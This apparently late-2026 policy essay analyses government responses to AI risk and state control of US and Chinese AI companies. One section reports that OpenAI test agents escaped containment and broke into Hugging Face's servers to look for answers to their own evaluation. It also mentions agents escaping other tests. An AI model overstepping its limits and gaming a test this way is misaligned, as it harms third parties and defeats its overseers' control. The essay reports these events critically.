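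That centre has a budget of $10 million, which the historian Niall Ferguson describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) as less than a senior researcher at a top company earns. It is about 1% of what Shulman and Thornley's proposals for AI safety and governance would cost each year. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes AI rules, raised more than $125 million in a year. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI law. It asked Congress to protect children and households' electricity bills, to create no new federal body to regulate AI, and to stop states from hindering American "global AI dominance".

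Governments showed less concern about extinction in Paris than they had at Bletchley, although the arguments were no weaker. By then the United States had a new president, the industry had become far more valuable, and officials worried more about China. Government concern that depends only on argument can evidently disappear with an election. The British institute, though, kept its staff and went on testing models under its new name.

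### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could find and exploit security flaws. Researchers relaxed the models' safety limits to see the most they could do, but did not give them direct access to the internet. The models got out anyway, inferred that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers to look for it. In the commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) compares this to a pupil who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

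About 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over about two and a half days. The number of agents comes from a legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no other effect on what its customers used.

The damage was small, but the systems pursued their goal by a method their makers had tried to block, which is a mild version of the behaviour that people who fear extinction describe. The arguments for expecting this were at least a decade old. Because the break-in has a known date, the official responses to it offer a rough test of whether incidents influence governments more than arguments do.

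Zhong Yan's commentary appeared on 24 July on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong Yan treated loss of control as a real risk, blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and complained that European rules were too strict for innovation. Zhong Yan also quoted Xi's call for AI to stay safe and controllable, from a speech on 17 July, probably before anyone outside the two companies knew about the incident. The incident gave Chinese writers a vivid example to support a position Xi had already taken.

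California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI's security was so poor (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. It seeks court orders to stop the alleged violations, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants.

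The size of those penalties depends on what a court counts. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. If each one is a violation, the penalty comes to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which would not trouble a company of OpenAI's size. California courts have often counted the people misled instead, and a million of them would bring the total to $5 billion. The court orders may matter more than either sum, since a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI runs its tests.

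In October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation begun that summer. According to CBS News, it was looking for violations of consumer protection law and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). By then the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

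None of these bodies could have acted on an argument about extinction risk alone. An attorney general can sue a company for allegedly telling the public its testing was safe when it wasn't, but not for creating a 10% chance of human extinction. Incidents are therefore far more useful to enforcement agencies than arguments are. Officials also have to describe the danger in terms the law covers, which here are deception, nuisance and consumer protection. Even if California won on every claim, the case would not establish whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

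Governments can act only on the incidents they hear about. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged at least 80 incidents to investigators, of which it had made 27 public. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to report serious safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control as one only if somebody is killed or injured. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers outside of testing. A company could therefore lose control of its agents dozens of times in tests without having to tell the state.

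### The leaders' call

On 21 September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It first mentions AI systems that had recently got round safeguards and broken into real computers, and then mentions warnings from scientists and executives. If the order reflects what persuaded the signatories, the break-in influenced them more than the warnings did.

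Another explanation, which fits nearly as well, is that a great deal happened between July and late September. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic前研究员离职警告* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, lists the main events. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what the company defines as a critical level of hacking ability. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep growing its models at full speed. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned in a public post that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with the fate of humanity. The post had more than 160 million views by 12 September.

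A prime minister who signed on the 21st might have been thinking of any of these. The events of 2023 also show that experts can produce a declaration without an incident. The evidence suggests that arguments and new AI abilities have been enough to get leaders to sign statements, while subpoenas and lawsuits have followed only when something went wrong.

The statement is modest. Its signatories ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", governments to coordinate their standards, and members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an international institution. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes this as a call for binding measures, but no signatory promised to pass a law or spend money. The list stayed open to new signatories, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier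 AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The United States, China and Britain were not among the original signatories.

Those who did sign gave their support quickly. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister texted Canada's to ask for help and got a reply within ten minutes. The leaders the reporters spoke to saw the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was raising US share prices.

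The leaders did not mention extinction in their text, although von der Leyen had quoted a warning about it in 2023. The companies were blunter, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling the United Nations two days later that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a response from the campaigning Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' words and said the urgency of the situation called for practical solutions.

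### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He has put this at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for an agreement that he wants to call the Manchester Compact:

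- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can trust that AI is a force for good, and it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail addresses loss of control directly, whereas the September call addressed it only in general terms. The other three would help to enforce the first. But the four guardrails do not assign anyone to stop a developer whose system failed the experts' checks. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could cover nearly all frontier companies if those two countries agreed to it. They may be less likely to agree if the compact gains a power to stop their developers.

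Burnham's statement relied heavily on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model always does what its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes these passages and gives a measure of how much research AI already does. By OpenAI's valuation, the work its research agents did in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting their shares.

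In 2023, Britain gave an institute the job of noticing danger from AI. Three years and two prime ministers later, the institute told Burnham that the danger was close, and he made it government policy to seek an agreement. This supports the point a reader of Tomasik's essay made in 2013, that governments would miss the danger if nobody had the job of noticing it. The institute's existence explains the policy better than a disaster or a public campaign does. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 22 September Burnham had already announced that he would use the G20 presidency to seek a deal.

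In late November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, and Burnham said in the same statement that the speed of the attack suggested they had used AI. He ordered an investigation, a review of lessons for other departments and a review of cyber defences across government. The government will also pass a cybersecurity law that requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and has promised an amendment that commits it to a further review.

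The budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The announcement doesn't give a separate figure for testing, so it doesn't show how much Britain will spend on the danger that Burnham called a tipping point. Britain also has no law on frontier AI. A parliamentary committee asked for one in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

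### One sentence in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published an essay on international AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

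It is one sentence in a long essay. It comes after mentions of faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and the danger that military AI will escalate a war by mistake, and before a passage on the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay also attacks unnamed countries for export controls and for forming exclusive clubs, which it blames for the lack of progress on joint risk assessment and limits on military AI.

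The essay's recommendations are much milder than its warning. Because the great powers don't trust each other, Qing Yuan proposes building trust by starting with subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. The essay calls for AI to remain under human control and for red lines, but it doesn't specify the red lines or ask anyone to slow down. Starting with easy subjects is reasonable if there are decades to build trust, but it is hard to reconcile with the intelligence explosion that many forecasters expect within a few years.

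The essay is still evidence against a common argument from Americans who oppose limits on AI, that China would never accept any. The party's own journal has now published a warning that the technology could threaten human survival. Four days after the essay appeared, Trump announced the guardrails that he said he and Xi had agreed on. The only detail American officials gave was that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

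### Anthropic's court test

Anthropic has gone further than most governments in drafting rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in the US Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes its contents. Outside evaluators would test models without needing a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

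Anthropic's court test refers to something close to extinction, which few official texts do, but the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous in order to stop it. A nuclear operator, by contrast, has to satisfy the regulator that its plant is safe before it gets a licence. The British institute sees no reliable evidence that present techniques can keep more capable systems safe. If it is right, a rule like the nuclear one would stop those systems, while Anthropic's test would let companies release any that the government could not prove dangerous.

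A judge could interpret the words "imminent" and "risk" in many ways. If a court read them as requiring a catastrophe to be more likely than not, the government could not act against a model with a 10% chance of killing everyone, even though the expected loss would be about 800 million lives. If the court instead accepted a small chance of catastrophe, provided it was near, it would still have to decide what "near" means for a system that may behave well for months before it does any harm.

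The bill is evidence of what one company thinks Congress might accept. Congress has not adopted it.

### Which dangers get money and rules

| Action | Danger named in the text | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Harm to children, electricity bills, losing dominance in AI | A request to Congress |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Weak safeguards, hacking, loss of oversight | Words |
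| FTC investigation, summer 2026 | Harm to consumers | Legal demands |
| California's lawsuit, November 2026 | Deception, hacking | Legal action under general laws |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Fakery, hacking, war, human survival | Words |
| Trump and Xi's guardrails, November 2026 | Military decisions without humans | Words |
| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Loss of control | A proposal |
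| British budget, November 2026 | Hacking, untested frontier models | Money |
| British cybersecurity bill | Hacking | A binding rule once it passes |
| EU AI Act, in force for these models | Loss of control, weapons, hacking | Binding rules |

Only one official text mentions human survival, and it contains no commitments. Leaders mention "loss of control" more often, and most go no further. The phrase may be a tactful way to refer to extinction, but it also covers an agent that deletes the wrong files, so a politician can use it without having decided how bad things could get. Most of the money and new rules address hacking, which has victims and which government departments already have a budget to deal with. Governments rarely describe job losses as a danger, and Burnham's statement mentions jobs only as something that AI could create.

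The EU's law is the main exception. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a 2025 code of practice, which calls for them to assess four kinds of risk: loss of control; hacking; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect the most capable models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

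The Act applies to anyone who sells in Europe, and few American companies would want to give up that market, so it could have more effect than Ferguson expects. He doubts that European rules can do much when Europe has only one notable AI company, France's Mistral. A bigger weakness is that the Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the July break-in outside the Commission's authority, because one of the models was unreleased and both were being tested. The exemption could also cover self-improving AI, which companies would develop in their own laboratories before selling it.

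## How far the United States and China have taken control of their AI companies

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In 2026, American officials used purchasing rules, export law, requests and threats to get what they wanted from AI companies. They mostly stayed on the lowest three rungs of the eight-rung ladder that runs from informal pressure to a state monopoly. China started higher on that ladder. It has required developers to register public chatbots since 2023, and state bodies own small stakes in some of the companies that build them.

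### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Early in 2026 the two fell out over how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon objected partly on principle to a private contractor imposing any limits.

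The Pentagon had little commercial leverage over Anthropic, unlike the Air Force and NASA when they dealt with chipmakers in the early 1960s. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year in early 2026, so the whole contract was worth about four days' revenue.

In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Fortune's view that this would have been "a sort of soft nationalization of Anthropic's production pipeline". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still refused to comply. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, but he and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might tamper with what they sell to the government. It is hard to see how Claude could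 be both essential enough to justify forcing Anthropic to supply it and untrustworthy enough to justify banning it.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to Fortune (2026). Phillip Torrone, who runs the electronics company Adafruit, thought OpenAI had got the same limits in different words. If he is right, the Pentagon could accept the limits and objected mainly to a supplier that insisted on enforcing them. About 100 employees at OpenAI and 856 at Google sided with Anthropic, signing a letter that urged their bosses to refuse both disputed uses.

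The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, with opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she ruled it unlawful in August and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work from Anthropic after the designation, which it would hardly have done if it really feared sabotage.

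Three appeal judges in Washington declined in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

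The Pentagon got much less than it wanted. It had tried to stop all military suppliers from doing business with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, and the company could have lost customers far outside defence. After the September ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it on Pentagon work. This is a customer's decision not to buy, extended to its suppliers, so it belongs on the purchasing rung. It did not make Anthropic drop its terms.

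The ban may not have covered the whole Defense Department. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's most capable model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help.

### Mythos and the June order

That model was Mythos, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic said Mythos did better than humans on some hacking tasks, and allowed only selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software to use it. The company made this decision itself and offered to help the government defend against such models. The Cairo Review argues that by doing so Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too dangerous to treat as ordinary products.

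Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies until 1 August to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, so that the director of the NSA could decide which models count as "covered frontier models". By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to such models. Under this scheme, officials can examine a model for up to 30 days before its developer shares it with other "trusted partners",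 and can help choose those partners.

Taking part is voluntary. Developers face no penalty for staying away, and their models do not have to meet any standard. The 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with selected partners, which may be long before public release, though many news reports described it as a review before public release. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new models.

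That last promise only stops officials from using this part of the order to demand a licence. They keep all their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Mythos or giving any foreigner access to it. The requirement also covered Fable, a version of Mythos for the general public. Such letters let the department impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a public rule. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

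Anthropic had launched the latest versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days earlier. It could not easily separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The export rule therefore in effect banned their release in the United States too.

Officials believed somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards, but gave no details. Press reports suggest they had heard about it from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic maintained the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. The department later let the company supply specific trusted partners, and on 30 June it withdrew the requirement. Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts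 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic was to cooperate with the government on a protocol, DW reports.

For eighteen days, officials had the final say over who could use Anthropic's best models. Their legal tool was export controls, the third rung, but it had the effect of licensing, the fourth. This was the furthest the US government went with any frontier company in 2026.

The government treated OpenAI more mildly. On 25 June two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began with about 20 organisations, though it said this was not how it preferred to release models. By 8 July the administration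 had lifted the limits. A White House official then disputed that it had given OpenAI a "green light", saying OpenAI had never needed permission (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

The official was right about the law, but when OpenAI received the request, a letter from the same administration had already kept Anthropic's models off the market for almost two weeks. OpenAI had good reason to think it might get a letter too. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models and regular consultation before big launches, even though the order calls the scheme voluntary. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, says the scheme could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

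Controlling which customers can use a model does not prevent harm that the model does during its developer's own tests. In July, during OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. It was the most capable version of the model that officials had just finished restricting.

### Shares for the public

By the summer of 2026 the US government had taken shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the government often got these shares in return for federal money originally granted without that condition. On 5 June Trump said that the government might also take shares in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Five days later he said that he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and that the public would become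 very rich. He presented this as a way to share profits, and did not mention deciding how the companies build AI.

OpenAI proposed that every leading American developer put 5% of its shares into a common fund, modelled on Alaska's state fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. OpenAI's own contribution would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave it in March. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had discussed the idea directly with Trump and Lutnick, and that it might need an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join, according to Tom's Hardware.

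Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) calls this a president demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. The timing gives that some support, because the offer became public a week after the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but the talks had reportedly been going on for more than a year. A 5% holding would give the government a financial interest in each decision about whether to delay an OpenAI model, though it would not let officials run the company.

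In July the talks were still at a conceptual stage, and by December 2026 there was no sign that the US government owned shares in any frontier AI company, though it had holdings in Intel and other suppliers. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar had invested in Anthropic by the end of 2025, but neither country has any evident say over what Claude does. A small stake without special rights brings a government money and perhaps some information, but little control.

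Senator Bernie Sanders wanted far more than 5%. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half of the largest AI companies. Firms with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue would pay a one-time tax equal to half their equity, in shares instead of cash. Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants* gives the fund's estimated value as $7 trillion and its yearly dividend as 5%. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to

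$7 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,030 each.

If half the equity is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion, many times the value of OpenAI. Most of the fund would therefore presumably be shares in companies such as Google and Microsoft, which do much else besides AI. A seven-member commission would hold the voting shares, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). Half the votes is just short of a majority, but the commission would win almost every vote where the other shareholders are numerous and divided. The bill would thus bring the United States close to the seventh rung, full ownership. The government would not have to buy the shares, because it would collect them as a tax.

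Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has nonetheless referred in a draft bill to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning rather than of an immediate plan.

### Nvidia's bargain over chip sales

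In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed for that market. That August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump at the White House, and the company made an unusual deal to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales in return for licences. Trump said that he had first asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down.

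American export law forbids the government to charge a fee for a licence, and members of both parties in Congress objected to selling chips to China on these terms. Nvidia accepted the terms anyway because it couldn't sell the H20 there without a licence. The deal belongs on the lowest rung, informal pressure, although the government's leverage came from export controls, the third rung.

Officials could use the same method on a frontier company without any new law. If the company needs a permission they control, they can ask for something in return. The Nvidia deal brought in little money because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

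### What the executives said and did

Two of the best-known AI executives talked openly about nationalisation in 2026. One was Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. In March he told a conference that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and let down the military, the government would nationalise its technology (Fortune, 2026). By June he was predicting full nationalisation within two years and said that Sanders's demand for 50% would soon look moderate. He had spent six months warning other executives, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026).

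Karp's warning also promotes working with the Pentagon, as Palantir does, but he gave a date, so anyone will be able to check his prediction by June 2028. He expects voters who have lost their jobs and generals whom the companies have refused to demand nationalisation. Unlike the usual case for a takeover, his argument doesn't depend on AI becoming a decisive weapon.

In a public question session around the time of the threat to Anthropic, Altman wrote that it might be better "if building AGI were a government project", and that he had long thought so. He said nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, but that close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important. In the same session, someone asked whether OpenAI's government contracts would oblige it to hand over an AGI to the Defense Department. Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national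 security partnerships, said no, because the company decides which models it deploys.

Four months later, OpenAI let officials choose the first customers for GPT-5.6. It had also taken the Pentagon contract and offered some of its shares, which largely fits Altman's remark about partnership. Anthropic cooperated more selectively. It obeyed the export letter at once, but it fought the Pentagon in court over how the armed forces could use its models and stayed out of the share proposal. Officials still intervened in both companies, though Anthropic's approach did it more harm.

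Both companies were also preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Owners might do this because they think seizure is unlikely, or because they fear it and want to cash out first, so the plans are weak evidence of what they expect.

### How China steers its companies

American commentators often assume that Beijing could nationalise its AI companies overnight. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to own them because it has far more power over private firms than Washington has. The review calls the Chinese approach "state steering".

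The Chinese Communist Party exercises part of its control from inside the companies. Its constitution requires any firm with at least three party members to form a party organisation, and company law obliges the firm to support it. In state-owned enterprises, these organisations help to make major decisions. In private firms they have no formal right to do so, but the party can use them to pass on information and instructions.

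Chinese state bodies also hold small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A state fund bought a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. The purpose at the time was to supervise news and video, and outsiders can't tell how far officials use these seats to influence AI. In 2025 funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu made more conventional investments in Zhipu, which develops large models. So the state owns part of some leading AI developers in China, unlike in the United States.

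Registration gives officials more direct control. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its model with the authorities. By the end of 2024, officials had accepted 302 such services. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions about listed forbidden subjects. Though officially a filing, this amounts to a licence because a company can't launch such a service without it.

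China's strictest AI rules mainly address what chatbots tell the public, particularly about politics. They exempt research and any model that a company uses only internally. They therefore start to apply at about the same point as the EU's, when a product reaches the public, and would not cover an AI system that improves itself inside a laboratory.

Beijing also influences AI developers through computing power. The Cairo Review describes how it presses large state-owned enterprises to build data centres that private developers can use. China's current five-year plan also covers government purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor capacity and direct it where officials want it. A developer that depends on such capacity has a strong reason to cooperate. But official direction doesn't guarantee success. In 2025 officials reportedly encouraged DeepSeek, one of China's best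 AI developers, to train a model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's.

China restricts people and deals as well. In early 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. DeepSeek's parent company was reportedly holding some employees' passports. The founders of Manus built a popular AI agent in China and then moved the company to Singapore, and at the end of 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026, and the state planning agency prohibited the purchase in April. The company had been based abroad for months by then, so the case weakens the idea that a developer can escape a determined government by moving.

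### Does ownership matter if the state can give orders?

The Chinese state has changed who controls one of the country's most valuable private companies without buying it. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have been the largest share sale in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech the month before. In January 2023 the company announced that he would give up control.

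The economic case for state ownership is that contracts cannot cover every situation, and an owner can decide what they leave open. Chinese officials can already decide these matters without owning the company, because a company that refused them could not expect a court to take its side. Ownership would give the state the company's profits and the formal right to appoint its managers, but would not make the company much more obedient.

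An American AI company can refuse its government's demands. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, won one of its two cases and was still selling Claude in December. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic, it could have replaced the executives who refused and got the terms it failed to get by threats. The United States therefore has more to gain from owning AI companies than China does, although it would find them harder to acquire.

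China is a better test than the United States of the claim that states do not leave decisive technology in private hands. Courts, free-market beliefs and the duty to pay owners the full price all restrain the US government, so it may have left AI companies private only because nationalising them is difficult. The Chinese government faces few of these obstacles and already owns the country's main arms makers, biggest banks and telephone networks, yet it has left its best AI developers largely in private hands.

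The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing hasn't taken over China's AI companies because doing so might destroy what it needs from them. Chinese developers rely on elite engineers, quick product cycles and fierce competition between cities and companies, and a state-run lab could lose its best people even if it had all the chips it wanted. Another possible explanation is that Chinese leaders don't yet regard AI as a decisive weapon. The Cairo Review sees no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's arms industry, though American officials have accused DeepSeek of helping the armed forces. On either explanation, believing that AI will matter has not been enough to make even a state as powerful as China take over the companies.

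That could change. The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider tougher measures:

- a company becomes indispensable and resists official guidance
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident
- a war or acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan
- American companies cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose aims differ from the state's
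- companies move their computing or ownership abroad, out of the state's reach

Even then, it expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing, compulsory access and direct instructions. Formal seizure would come only if those failed.

A believer in the takeover forecast could reply that a company which can't refuse the state is already effectively nationalised. By that definition, China nationalised its AI companies before they had built anything remarkable, and the forecast has come true there. But the forecast is then about control, and the soft nationalisation camp would not dispute anything it predicts.

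### How high each government climbed

| Action | Date | Rung | Stated reason | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bargain for 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China | August 2025 | 1, informal pressure | Money for the United States | Barely, since few sales followed |
| US threat to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic | February 2026 | 5, direct production (threat only) | Military access for all lawful uses | No, Hegseth never carried it out |
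| US supply chain risk designations | From February 2026 | 2, purchasing | Anthropic might tamper with Claude | One of two |
| US order on early federal access to models | June 2026 | 1, informal pressure | Hacking | Yes, but voluntary |
| US export licence for Mythos and Fable | June 2026 | 3, export controls, with the effect of 4 | Models might reach the wrong people | Withdrawn after 18 days |
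| US request to limit GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | 1, informal pressure | Security | Ended by 8 July |
| Talks on giving the US government AI shares | June and July 2026 | 6, minority stake (proposal) | Sharing AI's profits | No sign of a deal |
| Sanders's bill | June 2026 | Between 6 and 7, full ownership (proposal) | Public control and dividends | Not law |
| Chinese registration of chatbots | Since 2023 | 4, licensing | Security and content | Yes |
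| Chinese golden shares | 2021 and 2023 | 6, minority stake | Supervision of content | Yes |
| Chinese advice against travel to the US | 2025 | 1, informal pressure | Protecting secrets | Unclear |
| Chinese ban on Meta's purchase of Manus | April 2026 | 3, security rules | Rules on foreign investment | Yes |

The forecast of control without ownership fits this record best. Both governments intervened repeatedly, but neither took over a frontier company. In the United States, control has not grown in orderly steps. Hegseth threatened to use the fifth rung in February, before the administration had set up a voluntary review, and the strongest measure officials used lasted less than three weeks. Cheng and Katzke's forecast that officials would choose measures in no fixed order fits these events better than the Cairo Review's forecast that they would begin with information and move up from there.

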